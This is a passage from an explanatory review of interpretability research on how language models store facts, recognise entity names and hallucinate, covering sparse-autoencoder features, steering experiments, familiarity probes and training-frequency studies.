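Each $v_j$ is a pattern in the activations entering the matrix, and each $u_i$ is a pattern in the gradients at its output, which show how changes there would affect the loss. $C_{ij}$ is the weight that connects the two patterns. In the MLPs of three of the model's 32 layers, the team kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest. The method needs examples of memorised text only to choose which layers to edit.

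The table shows how much of its original score the model kept on each type of task.

| Task | Share of original score |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Perplexity rose by 20%, from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit did some general damage. But general damage can't easily explain the loss of facts, because the model could still answer factual questions when the prompt contained a source. The edit mostly damaged the model's use of facts stored in its weights.

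The difference between recitation and factual recall is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Merullo and colleagues counted a historical quote as recited only if the model got all of the last eight tokens right, which it still did for 16% of the quotes. If each token independently had an 80% chance of being right, all eight would be right about 17% of the time ($0.8^8$). Many factual answers are only a few tokens long, so the same damage per token would make far fewer of them wrong.

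Accuracy fell most on rare types of fact. It fell by 78% relative to the original model on the names of company chief executives, but hardly changed on the largest city in a country. The rarity ranking is approximate because it is based on an earlier OLMo model trained on different data. Rare facts, like memorised passages, may depend on weights used for few other texts, while common facts may depend on weights used for many.

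The results for mathematics weaken the case that the deleted components store memories. In one example, the edited model reasoned through a problem about sheep exactly as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The original model may have memorised such sums, or it may have calculated them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues cannot tell which. They also do not claim that the edit permanently removes memorised text, which might return after further training.

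Even if facts and recited passages share weights, a recitation probe is unlikely to distinguish a recalled fact from an invented answer. A model can state a fact correctly without reciting any passage, and Slonski deliberately chose a neuron that did not respond to factual knowledge as it did to memorised text.

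## How does a model signal that it recognises a name?

Many invented answers are responses to questions about subjects the model learned little about in training. The model has no memorised passage on such a subject to reproduce, so researchers have looked for a warning sign earlier, when it processes the name. Ferrando and colleagues examined activations at the last token of the name, where a transformer gathers stored information about the subject. They used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into parts that people can often interpret.

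### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find the property that its labels describe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a long list. For a residual stream vector $x$, it produces the approximation

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed direction in the residual stream, and $a_j(x)$ is how strongly that direction is present in $x$. A feature, sometimes called a latent, is a direction together with its strength. The SAE sets the strength to zero unless it passes a threshold, and a feature "fires" when its strength is above zero.

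Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of features that fire})$$

The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second penalises using many features at once, which pushes the SAE towards patterns that recur across many texts. In an invented example, the vector at the end of "LeBron James" might break down into a strong basketball feature, a weaker one for American men's names and a few others. Researchers name the features afterwards by reading the texts that activate them, so the names are interpretations.

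SAEs are also convenient for steering, because adding $\alpha d_j$ to the residual stream amounts to raising the strength of feature $j$ by $\alpha$. Ferrando and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 2 models.

### Features for known and unknown names

The team took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had Gemma 2 complete sentences about them, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled a subject known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. Then they recorded which features were active at the last token of each name.

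Let $f_j^{\text{known}}$ be the share of known subjects on which feature $j$ fires, and $f_j^{\text{unknown}}$ the share of unknown ones. The separation score for known subjects is

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature that fires on 85% of known players and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.75 (0.85 − 0.10). To find features that fire more often on unknown subjects, the team reversed the subtraction.

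A high score on players alone might come from something specific to basketball. The team therefore ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of subject and chose the top one. A feature that scores 0.5 on all four types ranks above one that scores 0.9 on three and 0.1 on the other. The team also excluded features that fired on more than 2% of random tokens, since those probably respond to something other than names.

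In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the separation scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The chosen known-entity feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity feature fires on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

In these examples, the unknown-entity feature could be responding to odd wording. To check this, the team used 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended. Unknown-entity features fired more often on these titles and known-entity features fired less often, which odd wording would not easily explain.

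These features separate known from unknown entities imperfectly. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested them on 800 subjects not used to choose the features. The known-entity feature had an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity feature had an AUROC of 0.745.

### Steering a model to decline or invent

The chat version of Gemma 2 2B sometimes declines to answer questions about unknown subjects, because Google included examples of this in its later training. Ferrando and colleagues asked it 100 such questions while adding the unknown-entity direction to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. The model then declined almost every time, for all four types of subject. Adding the direction could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player.

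Steering with the known-entity feature slightly reduced how often the model declined to answer. In one example, the unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but the steered model invented an answer. Editing the weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown-entity direction made it decline much less often.

Gemma Scope's SAEs were built from the base model, before Google trained it to hold conversations. Their features still affect whether the chat model declines to answer, which suggests that chat training connected a new behaviour to an existing signal.

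The two features also changed how the model looks up facts. In Gemma 2, the attention heads that carry information from the name to the end of the prompt attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the known-entity feature increased this attention, and steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced it, even for known names. Recognition may therefore affect recall as well as whether the model answers.

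The features had less influence on the model's reports about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a subject, the model was biased towards "yes" even for unknown subjects. The unknown-entity feature made "yes" less likely for known subjects, and the known-entity feature made "yes" slightly more likely for unknown ones.

Steering had less effect on whether Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer than it did for the 2B model. It also required adding a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector itself. If the two are at right angles, their sum points about 63° away from the original and is 2.2 times as long. The model may never produce such a vector on its own, so the experiments show that these directions can control the behaviour, but not that they normally do.

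### A default tendency to decline

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports related features in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To trace how the features interact, the researchers built a substitute model that replaces the MLP neurons with 30 million interpretable features. They could then graph which features raised or lowered others as the model answered a given prompt. Because the substitute is imperfect, they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the original model.

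One prompt concerns Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. When plain text about him breaks off after "plays the sport of", Claude continues with "Pickleball". This is a reasonable continuation, since a sport nearly always comes next. When a user asks in a conversation which sport he plays, Claude apologises and says it can find no record of him.

In the graph for the apology, sports features push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features that fire on any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so the model starts out inclined to decline. Features for unfamiliar names add to this tendency, and they too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

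The features associated with Michael Jordan activate others that represent known entities and known answers. These inhibit the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features, and the model answers "Basketball". On this account, the default stays on for Batkin because his name doesn't trigger that inhibition, so the model doesn't have to detect that he is unknown.

The experiments confirmed the main predictions. When the team raised the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they lowered the same features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

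However, raising the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer the Jordan question. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal strengths. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also caution that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes.

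### How a recognised name leads to an invented answer

The same circuit can produce an invented answer when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the Anthropic study, Claude said it could not confidently name one.

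In Batson's case, none of the known-answer features from the Jordan example fired, so the model declined by default. Karpathy's name activated several of them, though less strongly than Jordan's had. They inhibited the features for declining, and the model answered with the title that was most plausible given what it had learned about Karpathy's field.

When the team strongly suppressed the known-answer and known-entity features on the Karpathy question, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined. This supports the idea that recognising his name had prevented it from declining. The circuit's weakness is that recognising a name can lead the model to answer even when it hasn't learned the particular fact. Users are then most at risk of a wrong answer when a subject is famous enough to be recognised but not covered well enough for the model to have learned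 the detail they ask about.

A model should also make the opposite error, declining to give facts it has stored because it doesn't recognise the name strongly enough. A handful of traced prompts can't show how common either error is, so the study leaves open how many hallucinations arise this way.

### Do models use these features at their normal strength?

Che and Li tested whether the features published by Ferrando and colleagues matter when they stay within their normal range. They first repeated the original steering on 400 questions about unknown subjects, and the share that Gemma 2 2B declined to answer rose from 33% to 79%. The effect was smaller than in the original study, perhaps because Che and Li used the lowest of the original steering strengths and graded answers differently.

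Next, they changed the unknown-entity feature only at the last token of the name, using 400 new questions. Setting it near the top of its normal range (about the 95th percentile) raised the rate of declining to answer by 1.5 percentage points, indistinguishable from no effect. Setting it to the extreme value that the original steering reaches raised the rate by 12 points. Much of the original 46-point effect therefore probably came from steering the tokens after the name.

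They also swapped the feature's value between matched questions, one about a known subject and one about an unknown subject. If $D$ is the rate of declining, the share of the natural difference that a swap reproduces is

$$\frac{D(\text{known name, value from unknown name}) - D(\text{known name})}{D(\text{unknown name}) - D(\text{known name})}$$

The reverse swap gives an unknown name the value from a known one and measures how much of the difference disappears. Che and Li ran both tests on the two published features. They also tested a broader direction in Gemma and another in Llama 3.1 8B. Each direction is the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names.

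| What they swapped | Share of the difference reproduced | Share removed by the reverse swap |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Broader direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Broader direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 |

In Gemma, swapping in the unknown-entity feature's value accounted for only about 3.4 of the 27.7 percentage points of natural difference. None of the four results for the published features was clearly different from zero. Both tests can detect strong effects, as a set of 147 features for subject–verb agreement in a small Pythia model scored about 0.95 on each.

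The broader directions did better. In Llama, adding the value from an unknown name was nearly enough to make the model decline, but removing it from an unknown name changed little, presumably because the model had other sources for the same information. In Gemma, removing the value had a much larger effect than adding it, which suggests that the direction is one of several things the model needs in order to decline. Familiarity seems to influence declining in both models, but no single feature or direction accounts for all of that influence.

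Another experiment tested whether the known-entity feature helps the model recall facts. Che and Li asked about the same subject under a common name and a rare one, such as the video game Battlefield Play4Free and its abbreviation BFP4F. Across 500 pairs, the common name raised both accuracy, by 11.2 points, and the feature's value. Copying the whole residual stream vector from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the feature's value recovered none, which suggests that the feature accompanied successful recall in this test but did not cause it.

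Results from a larger model are similar. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a feature in Qwen3.6-27B that separated known from unknown subjects with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering it did not improve the model's choice of when to decline. Disabling 200 features at once had a far larger effect than disabling 200 random ones, but the effect was harmful. Wrong answers about known subjects rose from 62% to 77%, and right answers fell from 8% to zero.

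### Detecting a name and deciding to decline

The direction that best detects an unfamiliar name may also differ from the one that best controls whether the model declines to answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the two groups perfectly. Names like Norlandia make this an easy test, but one attention head also separated common real subjects from obscure ones almost perfectly.

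Controlling whether the model declined to answer was much harder. Steering along the difference between the average activations for invented and real subjects made it decline less often, not more. Amplifying an SAE feature that fired on 88% of the invented subjects and none of the real ones had no effect on declining, even at 50 times its normal strength. Steering worked better with a direction built from the model's output vocabulary to favour cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The". This cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%.

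They then compared this direction with another that favours words typical of a refusal. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For two unrelated directions in a space of this size, the cosine is typically within about 0.02 of 0, so these two were weakly related.

Galeone and colleagues also tested the cautious direction after turning it 15° towards the refusal direction. On a separate set of questions, the model then declined 73% of those with obviously invented names, up from 40%, and 60% of those with more plausible ones, up from 13%. It wrongly declined only one of 55 questions about real subjects. The rotation may have contributed little to this improvement. The paper does not report how the original direction performed on the same questions, and in a preliminary test on 20 invented subjects, the model declined 17 with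 the original direction and 18 with the rotated one.

A small cosine doesn't rule out control, as Galeone and colleagues conclude. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, computed a familiarity direction in the newer Gemma-4-12B from questions in Polish about athletes. Its cosine with a separate direction for declining was only −0.14, but steering along it determined whether the model declined. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised the share of questions about famous athletes that the model declined from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" lowered the share for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model made up fluent biographies instead. Random directions of the same length never made the model decline in Polish and often reduced its output to nonsense.

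These changes were much smaller than those of Ferrando and colleagues. The vector added to push the model towards "unfamiliar" was about 39% as long as the residual stream vector, and the one added to push it towards "familiar" was about 13% as long. But Brzezinka added the vector at every token, including those of the answer, and used the same athletes (42 in each group) to compute the direction and to test it. The experiment confirms that steering familiarity can control whether a newer model declines to answer, but it does not establish that the model's ordinary familiarity signal does so. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder also report, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, that steering can change how a model handles unknown entities with little disruption to its other behaviour.

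The famous athletes that Gemma-4-12B declined to discuss were mostly those whose names its activations marked as less familiar (AUROC 0.955). Among obscure and invented athletes, the same measure barely predicted which questions the model would decline, but activations in later layers did predict this (AUROC at least 0.96). The middle layers may therefore register how familiar a name is, and later layers may combine that with other information to determine whether the model answers.

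### Models that recognise names but do not decline

Claude tends to decline to answer by default, but not all language models do. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish chat models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented subjects. Simple measures of activation concentration separated the famous names from the invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95 in every model. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented, the models declined only twice and hedged once.

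The later study found the same pattern in other model families. Brzezinka collected 1,600 answers each from Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B, and none of the models ever declined to answer. Their activations still separated real names from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. All three had gone through chat training, so chat training alone does not teach a model to act on its familiarity signal.

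Galeone and colleagues found that even small models differ widely in how often they decline questions about invented subjects. On a small set of these questions, Llama 3.2 1B declined every one, Qwen 2.5 1.5B declined about 40%, and Gemma 2 2B usually invented an answer. They also compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. Before chat training, real subjects produced activations further along the cautious direction than invented ones did, but afterwards invented subjects were further along. The direction hardly changed. This fits the view that chat training connects recognition to declining, and that the strength of the connection depends on how developers train the model.

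Even in a model that sometimes declines to answer, familiarity with a name is only one influence on whether it does. Gemma-4-12B declined 52–64% of the time when Brzezinka asked about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of the time for cities. The subjects covered the same range of popularity in each category, so the model seems to have learned to be especially cautious about describing people.

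## Does the recognition signal track how much the model has seen?

Activations separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and steering along that difference can make some models decline to answer. It is less clear what this recognition signal measures. It might rise steadily with the number of times a name appeared in training, or it might only sort names into two groups. It might also depend on how much the model has learned about the subject, however often the name appeared. Researchers need to know how often each name appeared in training to distinguish these possibilities, and most studies of recognition lack those counts.

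### What counts as "known"

Researchers have used several criteria to label names as known, but none counts how often a name appeared in the training data. Ferrando and colleagues based their labels on whether the model answered correctly. Using the signal to predict accuracy would then be circular, because accuracy had already determined the labels. In the first of two studies of Polish names, Brzezinka chose celebrities who presumably appeared often in the models' training data. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats entities from well-known fiction as familiar and newly constructed ones as unfamiliar, because the training data was inaccessible.

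Invented names are useful because the model has never seen them. But comparing them with names it has seen can't show whether a signal distinguishes ten exposures from ten million.

Popularity is the usual substitute for a count of how often something appears in a model's training data. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tested this substitute against the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo 3 models. They sampled 5,000 Wikidata entries for each of five types, such as people and products, and counted how often each entry's names appeared in those tokens. They kept the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent entries of each type. Wikipedia page views had an average rank correlation of 0.755 with the counts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

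That figure depends heavily on the choice of very frequent and very rare names. If page views ranked every frequent name above every rare one but ordered the names at random within each group, the correlation would still be 0.75. The actual correlation within the groups was 0.41 for the frequent names and 0.10 for the rare ones. Some drop is normal when the range of counts is narrower, but page views are evidently a very poor guide to which of two rare names a model has seen more often.

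Other comparisons are no more reassuring. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.255 between how often entities appear in Wikidata and in Dolma, OLMo's training data. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports one of 0.351 between page views and mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, report a much higher figure, 0.70, averaged over 22 models. But they compared page views with the models' own familiarity signals, so the result can't show that either one follows exposure.

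Even direct counts depend on how researchers identify mentions of a subject. When Gottesman and colleagues searched their training data for names as plain text, as few as 27% of the matching passages were about the right subject, compared with more than 97% when they used their labelled mentions. A subject can also have several names. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the subject, such as "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". In a preliminary test, changing the name changed whether Pythia-12B was right in 23.7% of cases. Accuracy was related to how often the particular name appeared, but the subject's total frequency under all its names often helped to predict accuracy too. A model therefore seems to apply some of what it learned under one name to another,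 and neither count is complete.

### Does a model keep any record of frequency?

Mozafari and colleagues also asked the two OLMo models which of two names was more popular and turned the answers into a ranking. The 32-billion-parameter model's ranking correlated with the true counts at 0.31 among rare names and 0.51 among frequent ones. Both correlations are higher than those for page views, so the model retains some information about exposure that page views lack. But it may not store this information as a frequency, since a model that knows a city is a national capital can infer that people write about it a lot.

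Frequency can also influence answers that have nothing to do with popularity. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and tested them on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose whichever country appeared more often in their training data. This tendency peaked at about step 200 and had mostly faded by step 1,000, though it never disappeared completely. It was much weaker when the team selected training text in which all countries appeared about equally often, which is good evidence that frequency caused it. A similar early phase occurred in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

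These experiments tested behaviour, but a model can use frequency without carrying it in the activations researchers probe. According to *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023), BERT and GPT-2 encode the frequency of single words in the output layer, which converts the final vector into word probabilities. In BERT, the vectors entering this layer are almost at right angles to the frequency direction (average absolute cosine 0.08). Names of people and places may work differently, since a model has to gather information about them from several tokens.

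### Predicting counts from a model's internals

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, made the most direct attempt to recover counts from inside a model. They started from the way a model gets from a subject to an answer, for example from "John Lennon" to "The Beatles" when asked which band he sang in. If $s$ is the vector at the subject in a middle layer and $o$ is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer, the real computation passes through many non-linear steps. For some types of fact, though, a much simpler formula comes close:

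$$o \approx W s + b$$

The team estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples of each of 24 types of fact, then measured the formula's faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is how often the formula gives the same answer as the model. Causality is how often using the formula to edit the subject's vector makes the model give a chosen different answer, such as that Miles Davis played the guitar.

Across types of fact, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subjects and answers appeared together in training, compared with 0.66 for the counts of subjects alone and 0.59 for answers alone. In OLMo-7B, the formula worked almost perfectly for types of fact whose subject-answer pairs had appeared more than about 1,000 times on average, whether the model reached that number early or late in training. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B.

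Merullo and colleagues then did the reverse, training a random forest to predict counts from measures such as faithfulness and causality. They tested it on types of fact that it had not been trained on. About 70% of its predictions of how often an answer appeared were within a factor of ten of the true count. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, its predictions were off by a factor of 8, compared with 67 for predictions based only on the model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the right answer. The activations therefore contain information about frequency that the outputs do not show.

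The method did much worse at predicting how often a subject and an answer appeared together, where it barely beat guessing the average. This is a serious weakness for studying recall, because how often the two appear together predicts accuracy better than how often each appears separately.

It also transferred unevenly between models. When the team trained it on OLMo and tested it on GPT-J, 65% of its predictions for answers were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 31% for guessing the average. In the other direction, the figures were 49% and 41%. The table gives some predictions for GPT-J.

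| Fact used for the prediction | Name counted | Predicted count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menangle Park is in Australia | Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 |
| Arcturus is in the constellation Boötes | Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 |
| Prince William's mother is Princess Diana | Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 |
| Prince Harry's mother is Princess Diana | Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 |

The method's prediction of how often Princess Diana's name appeared was 44 times higher when it started from William than when it started from Harry, although the true count was the same. The measures must therefore partly reflect how the model links two particular names, not just how often one of them appeared. They also differ from the familiarity signal, which researchers read from a name without asking the model for any fact.

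### Ten bands of popularity

Brzezinka's second study tested whether the familiarity signal varies by degree. The famous and invented names in the first study had been too easy to tell apart to reveal finer differences. This time, Brzezinka collected the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, divided them evenly into ten bands by their page views on Polish Wikipedia over a year, and added 240 invented names. Brzezinka then applied probes to the activations of 12 chat models at the last token of a short question about each name.

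Each probe learned to separate invented names from real names in the three highest popularity bands. Brzezinka then checked whether the probe's score rose with page views among the real names.

| Model family | Polish training | Models | Rank correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | Built for Polish | 4 | 0.35–0.57 |
| PLLuM | Extra pretraining on Polish text | 3 | 0.28–0.36 |
| Gemma 4 | No special focus | 2 | 0.09 |
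| Qwen3 | No special focus | 3 | 0.00–0.11 |

The largest Gemma and Qwen models still separated real names from invented ones, but their scores were nearly flat across the ten bands, so for these names the signal was roughly yes-or-no rather than graded. In Bielik-11B, the score rose across the whole range. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the correlation stayed close to zero in Qwen models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

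Two before-and-after comparisons support the idea that Polish training made the signal graded. The correlation rose from 0.10 in Mistral NeMo 12B to 0.28 in the PLLuM model built from it, and from 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.36 in the PLLuM model built from that. Architecture and size were the same within each pair. However, the PLLuM models also had their own chat training, so the extra pretraining may not account for the whole increase.

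Training the probes on popular names ties their scores to popularity by design, but this can't be the main explanation for the gradation, because Brzezinka trained the Gemma and Qwen probes in the same way and they showed almost none. A better objection is that Polish page views may be a poor guide to what was in Gemma's and Qwen's training data. If that data contained little about nearly all of these people and places, exposure varied too little to produce a graded signal. Qwen3-14B was right only 16% of the time even about those in the highest popularity band. The same models might well show a graded signal for American athletes.

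The correlation also depends heavily on which names are sampled. Familiarity and page views had an average correlation of 0.75 on the first study's 336 real names, half famous and half obscure, but no model's correlation exceeded 0.57 when popularity was spread evenly. A clean separation between the famous and obscure groups would be enough to produce the 0.75, although Brzezinka reports that a correlation remained among the famous names.

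The spelling of a name also contributes to the recognition signal. A classifier that used only letter patterns separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.79. The probes for the largest model in each family scored between 0.86 and 0.93, so they detected more than spelling, but probably not familiarity alone.

The recognition signal and accuracy both rise with a subject's popularity, so it is hard to tell whether the signal tracks exposure or knowledge. Bielik-11B answered correctly 6% of the time in the least popular band and 68% in the most popular. The signal still helped predict wrong answers after Brzezinka adjusted for page views and type of subject. But page views are a noisy measure of exposure, so the remaining link could reflect either knowledge or exposure that page views miss.

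Brzezinka could make Gemma-4-12B decline almost at will by steering it along the familiarity direction. A separate direction, computed from the model's own refusals at a later layer, gave less control over declining. Steering away from it cut the share of unfamiliar athletes that the model declined to discuss from 73% to 36%, but steering towards it added at most 7 percentage points and had no effect for famous athletes.

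The probe's main advantage as a filter is that it works before the model writes anything. Without a filter, Bielik-11B gave wrong answers for 84% of the subjects. When it answered only for those with the highest familiarity scores, the error rate, averaged over every possible cut-off, was 70%. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers, also reached 70% but needed five answers per question. Averaged across four models, semantic entropy had a lower error rate than the probe (71% against 80%). Most of that difference came from Gemma, where the grader usually marked declining to answer as correct.

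Brzezinka worked alone. The 12 models tested came from four families, whose members share training data and methods, so they provide much less evidence than 12 independent models would. The page views were more recent than the models' training data. The steering results come from one model and one type of subject.

### KEEN: predicting knowledge from a name

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe called KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities) to predict what share of questions about a subject a model will answer correctly. The probe uses only the model's activations for the subject's name. For example, Pythia 12B correctly answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington, so the probe's target for his name was 0.67.

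The model reads "This document describes George Washington". KEEN takes the residual stream at the last token of the name from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way up, then rescales and averages the three vectors to get a single vector $z$. Its prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

where $\theta$ is a list of learned coefficients and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and the model's actual accuracy.

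Gottesman and Geva used 3,472 subjects, with an average of 5.3 questions each, and kept a fifth of the subjects for testing. Across six models, KEEN's predictions correlated with the model's accuracy on each subject at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for page views. KEEN therefore explained 34–46% of the variance in accuracy between subjects, and page views explained 6–10%.

This comparison probably exaggerates KEEN's advantage. KEEN was trained on accuracy labels, whereas Gottesman and Geva used raw page views. Page views are also extremely skewed, with a few subjects receiving most of the traffic, and the correlation they used measures linear relationships. Taking the logarithm of page views first might have raised their correlation with accuracy considerably.

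KEEN may also have learned which types of subject tend to have easy questions. In a version of the probe that used the model's vocabulary, words such as "Players" and "Senator" raised the predicted accuracy, while fragments such as "lys" and "dep" lowered it. Gottesman and Geva suggest that the vectors for little-known subjects contain less meaningful content. But if questions about politicians are easier for a model than questions about songs, a probe could get some of its accuracy just by detecting that the subject is a politician.

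Two other results suggest that KEEN measures something more general. Without further training, a probe trained on question answering also predicted how much of a model's written biographies Wikipedia would support, with a correlation of about 0.6. KEEN's scores also rose when the model learned more. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. On average, accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 16 percentage points and its KEEN score by 18.

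For 256 other subjects, accuracy fell but the KEEN scores hardly changed. Gottesman and Geva think the model may still encode these facts but recall them less well. If so, KEEN measures what a model has stored more than what it can use, although it learned from correct answers. Alternatively, the probe may be insensitive to the kind of damage that fine-tuning causes.

### A count, a category or a measure of knowledge?

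The familiarity signal is not a useful count of how often a model has seen a name. Even the best method for recovering frequencies is typically wrong by a factor of 8, and it uses how a model connects names rather than whether it recognises them. The signal fits better as a category, familiar or unfamiliar, because every model in Brzezinka's second study separated real names from invented ones, even models whose signal barely varied with popularity. But a category doesn't explain Bielik's steady rise across the ten bands or KEEN's success at predicting different levels of accuracy.

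The graded part of the signal seems more likely to reflect what a model has learned about a subject than how often the name appeared in its training text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) illustrates the difference with a famous bridge whose name appears thousands of times in training text, though only a small fraction of those mentions include its opening year. More mentions strengthen recognition of the name without necessarily teaching the model the year. The gap between recognising a name and knowing a date about the subject was wider for more prominent subjects.

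The evidence for this interpretation is indirect. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia paragraphs increased exposure and knowledge together, so we can't tell which of them raised the KEEN scores. A better experiment would train one model on text that repeats a name but gives few facts about it, and another on text that mentions the name equally often but adds new facts each time. If the signal tracks knowledge, it should be stronger in the second model. Researchers could also use the labelled training data from Gottesman and colleagues to compare real subjects with equal counts.

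A probe's labels also affect what it measures. Brzezinka's probes learned to separate popular names from invented ones, while KEEN learned to predict accuracy, though the activations hold both kinds of information. KEEN is more useful for estimating how reliable a model is about a subject, but it gives one score for the whole subject. It might predict that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly, but it can't predict whether the model will correctly name the military academy he attended.

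## Why do models make errors about subjects they recognise?

Cheang and colleagues argue that many errors about familiar subjects are hard to find because the model produces them the same way it produces correct answers.

A learned link between Barack Obama and Chicago can help a model complete "Barack Obama taught law in the city of" correctly, but it can also lead the model to give Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. Cheang and colleagues call this wrong birthplace an associated hallucination, because a learned link to the subject produced it. "Portland" as the birthplace of the unknown Brenda Johnston is an unassociated hallucination, because the model has no such link to use. They call correct answers factual associations. (Their own example of a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago. In fact he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so the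 example looks rather like an associated error itself.)

### Where the wrong associations come from

Documents that mention Obama and Chicago may be about his career, his home or a speech, and pretraining rewards the model for predicting "Chicago" in all of them. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) argues that models tend to learn which words appear together instead of the fact that connects them, but its experiments cover only new facts taught by fine-tuning.

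How often a subject and answer appear together only partly explains these errors. *Beyond Scaling* (2025) describes facts that a model gets wrong even though the subject and answer often appear together, because each appears far more often without the other. It also describes rare facts that the model gets right because the answer appears almost every time the subject does. Suppose Honolulu appears in 10,000 documents about Obama and Chicago in 100,000. A model might wrongly name Chicago as his birthplace, even though few facts appear in as many as 10,000 documents. According to *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), the rate of such errors rises roughly with the logarithm of the imbalance, so each tenfold increase in the imbalance adds about the same amount to the error rate.

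In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) examined the wrong answers models give when asked for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. Depending on the type of question, about 40–70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were better known than the right answer, and 20–40% appeared with the subject in more Wikipedia articles than the right answer did. For example, a model may name a film's producer as its director.

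Most wrong answers were no more strongly linked to the subject than the right answer was. When GPT-3.5 got a film's director wrong, the person it named appeared with the film in a median of two Wikipedia articles, compared with five for the real director. Wikipedia is only part of the training data, so these counts may miss some links, but they suggest that co-occurrence explains a minority of errors.

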